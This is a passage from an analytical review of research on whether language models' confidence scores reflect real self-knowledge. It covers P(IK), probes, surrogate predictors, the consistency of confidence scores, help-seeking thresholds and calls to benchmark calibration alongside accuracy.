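In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show that a confidence score can be well calibrated without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. The simulated model answers each question ten times. Each question has its own probability of a correct answer, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One confidence score equals this probability, so all ten answers to a question get the same score, whether right or wrong. This score has an ECE close to zero, a Brier score of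 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

This score's AUROC of 0.83 is higher than that of many of the real scores described earlier, even though the score cannot be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. A score may therefore be well calibrated and discriminate well across questions only because it reflects how hard each question is. Whether this amounts to self-knowledge depends on where the estimate of difficulty comes from.

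### Whether the information is about the model itself

The surrogate studies are evidence against the third premise, because a second model's confidence often predicts the first model's mistakes nearly as well as the first model's own stated confidence does. P(IK), the "probability that I know", was an early attempt to measure a model's own knowledge directly.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question and using the share that were right as the target. They added an extra output to the language model and trained the whole model to predict this share from the question alone. With their 52-billion-parameter model, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864.

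P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although P(IK) training hadn't included source documents. Hints for math problems also raised P(IK), and good hints raised it more than misleading ones.

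None of this rules out the possibility that P(IK) mainly measures how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of equal size, A and B, which had learned from different text. They looked only at trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

| Which model was right | Number of questions | Mean score, model A | Mean score, model B |
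|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

On questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not, each model had higher P(IK) scores for the set it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would tend to score higher on the same set, so P(IK) does contain some information about the particular model. But the differences are only about six percentage points.

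#### Newer tests

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer an MMLU question correctly, given only the question, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict whether Llama would be correct, was right 78.2% of the time.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted whether those answers were correct better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, so the result doesn't show whether Llama has information about itself that Qwen lacks.

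In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations at the end of the question, and others used a different model's. On full test sets, probes using the model's own activations predicted no better in math, and on factual questions they predicted better for only one of the three models.

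The three models tended to get the same questions right, which could hide any private information. If Gemma and Llama usually succeed together, signs that Gemma will succeed also predict Llama's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they still had no advantage in math.

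The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory. The difficulty of a math problem depends more on its structure, which is available to any model.

They put the advantage at about 5%, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC rather than in percentage points. When they added a fourth, larger model, the advantage on TriviaQA ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Judging from the published figures, a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, compared with 0.7 to 0.75 on the full test set. The models' activations therefore contain private information about factual knowledge, but it was barely useful for telling which of two models knew the answer.

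Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour also disagree. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's behaviour matched its own self-predictions no better than it matched other models' self-predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning. Neither study is directly about whether answers are correct.

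The third premise is therefore partly true. Most of the information in these scores seems to be about the question, with a small part specific to the model. The internal confidence signals described earlier show that a model computes an estimate, but they do not show how much of that estimate is about the model itself.

### New kinds of questions

The original P(IK) results showed problems with the fourth premise. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither version's P(IK) training included the grade-school math problems.

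| Test | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school math | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was over four times as high as it was after training on arithmetic too. On story completion, where the model supplies a missing word, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, even when the model could answer. The Brier score on this task was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant P(IK) of 0.5 would get. As with the corrections and trained surrogates described earlier, ranking carried over to new tasks better than calibration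 did.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found similar limits with a simpler method in *No Answer Needed*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly, using the model's activations just after it had read the question. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. They did less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning, so a model's ability to anticipate its success on factual questions is not good evidence that it can do the same for math.

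### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A model that knows its limits should be about equally confident when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Xia and colleagues tested ten kinds of confidence score on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They worded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", while keeping the question the same. They also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the scores of answers that meant the same thing with those of answers that didn't.

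Nearly all the scores were steady. Robustness to new instructions ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on two of the datasets, where 1 means no variation. But the scores also changed very little when the meaning of the answer changed. The paper measures this sensitivity as the average gap between scores for answers with different meanings, compared with the gap between scores for answers that mean the same. It was at most 0.25 on these two datasets, and below 0.1 for most methods.

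Steadiness is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a constant score is perfectly steady. P(IK) is computed without the answer, so its sensitivity was bound to be zero, yet it ranked best overall across the paper's six measures.

Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, because two different wrong birthdays should both get low scores and two correct answers to an open question should both get high ones. The measure doesn't check which answers were right, so it can't show how much the scores should have changed. Still, confidence should differ much more between "Rembrandt" and "Frans Hals" than between two ways of writing "Rembrandt".

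### Whether the scores fit together

If confidence scores express beliefs about the world, they should also obey the rules of probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a model must show some consistency of this kind before we can say it has beliefs. If a model seemed to accept both "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven", but with very different confidence, it would be unclear what it believed.

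*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested such rules, mainly on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. It compared stated confidence, P(True) and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

Their clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from answers that can't all be right. On short factual questions, the confidence scores for a question's different answers should add up to 1, but the total was off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True). A total this far from 1 means the model was highly confident in several conflicting answers. The agreement score avoids this inconsistency because its shares always add up to 1.

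The paper's most prominent result is less convincing. The experiment compared confidence on two-step questions, such as "Where was the author of this book born?", with confidence on the second step alone, with the right author named. Matta and colleagues argue that confidence should never be higher on the full question, because the second step is easier. The agreement score was higher on the full question for 31% of questions.

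But a model can break this rule and still be consistent. Suppose the question is where the author of a book was born, and the model is 90% sure that a famous novelist wrote the book and certain that this novelist was born in London. It should then be at least 90% confident in "London". If the real author is obscure, the model may have little confidence about where that person was born. It is then more confident about the full question than about the real author's birthplace, because it is mistaken about who wrote the book. Some of the 31% may be mistakes of this kind, and the paper's figure doesn't separate them from real inconsistencies.

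The agreement score also changed by an average of 0.163 when a question was reworded. Matta and colleagues attribute this to sampling separately for each version. With only 16 samples per version, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.14 if the true share were one half, so the wording itself may have little effect. Stated confidence barely changed, but mainly because it was almost always close to 1.

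*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It used calibrated probes to estimate a model's beliefs and found that they were rarely fully consistent, but that small adjustments usually made them so. Both studies could be right because they measured different things. Probabilities read from a model's activations may be nearly consistent even when the numbers it writes are not.

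The evidence is mostly against the fourth premise. A model's scores may keep some ability to rank answers on similar questions, but they are often poorly calibrated on new tasks. Written confidence can also be high for answers that contradict each other.

### What recognising a limit requires in practice

A model that reports 30% confidence but answers anyway makes little use of its estimate. To recognise a limit in practice, a system needs a confidence threshold below which it does something other than answer, such as declining, looking up the information or asking a person.

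The right threshold depends on how much the help would improve the answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, getting help costs c, the model has probability p of being right on its own, and it would have probability r with help. The expected cost is L(1 − p) without help and c + L(1 − r) with it. The system should therefore seek help when:

p < r − c/L

Suppose a mistake costs $10 and a search costs $1. If the chance of a correct answer after a search, r, is 95%, the system should search whenever p, the chance of a correct answer without one, is below 0.85. If r is only 50%, the threshold falls to 0.40. The system therefore needs estimates of both p and r to make this decision well. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant article, which suggests that one score could help to estimate both, though the system would have to retrieve the article first.

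Chen and colleagues tested such thresholds with the combined score described earlier, which they compute before a model answers. They sent questions with low scores to a search tool or a larger model. This reduced costs while preserving overall performance, because the system could skip the extra step when the first model was likely to be right. The system also didn't have to generate a long answer to find out how confident the model was.

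Some models already seem to act on this kind of information. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models replied "I don't know", their probe scores tended to be low. This correlation doesn't prove that the internal signal caused the reply, but it links the signal to a useful action.

The confidence estimate doesn't have to come from the model that answers. Xiao and colleagues compared coverage, the share of questions a system could answer while keeping its error rate to 5%. Coverage was 30.0% higher with their trained surrogate than with Llama 3 70B's own P(True). A system can therefore withhold answers that are likely to be wrong even if the model that produced them can't identify them.

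### Calibration as a primary target

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that developers should evaluate and train language models for calibration as a primary goal, alongside accuracy. They use the word broadly, for four kinds of mismatch:

- **Probabilistic miscalibration:** the model's outputs don't follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time.
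- **Semantic miscalibration:** confidence doesn't match how often answers are correct, which is the usual meaning.
- **Distributional miscalibration:** the model's outputs cover too little of the range of valid responses, as when its stories keep repeating the same clichés.
- **Metacognitive miscalibration:** the model misjudges its own abilities. It may answer when it should use a tool, or spend almost 1,000 tokens working out 2 + 3.

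The last kind is the closest to failing to recognise a limit. Hu and colleagues consider it especially important for agents, since a bad decision at one step can affect every later step. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right has only a 67% chance of getting them all right. If it estimated its chance at each step as 99.9%, it would put its overall chance at 98% and would have little reason to ask for help.

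The paper calls for every benchmark to report calibration measures alongside accuracy, and for agent benchmarks to compare confidence with whether the whole task succeeded. It also calls for training methods that preserve the calibration of base models. It considers three objections.

One objection is that the four kinds of miscalibration are separate problems with separate solutions. For example, searching for facts reduces hallucination, while more random sampling makes stories more varied. Hu and colleagues reply that such fixes work around a shared weakness in how models represent their own uncertainty. This reply goes further than their evidence. They say elsewhere that their framework is for diagnosis and that they don't claim to identify a single cause. A model could also become much better at judging its answers and still write clichéd stories.

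Calibration may well improve as models become more capable, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's poor results show that a new model can still be badly calibrated. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which errors accumulated at about the same rate during text generation in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. That study concerned the uncertainty in generated text, so it doesn't settle whether larger models are better at judging their answers. ConfidenceBench gives mixed evidence on that question, and the reasoning models in LifeEval were clearly better than the others.

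The third objection is that users often prefer a direct answer and find hedging unhelpful. Hu and colleagues reply that a system can have a reliable confidence score without showing it to users. The system could use the score to decide when to search or call in a person, then answer without giving any percentages. This is a good reply because most of the benefit comes from the decisions the score makes possible.

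Developers who competed on ECE alone could do well by giving every answer the same confidence score. Hu and colleagues also recommend the Brier score, which would penalise this, but the comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shows that Brier scores should be reported alongside accuracy. Benchmarks would be more informative if they also included tasks unlike those that developers used to adjust the scores.
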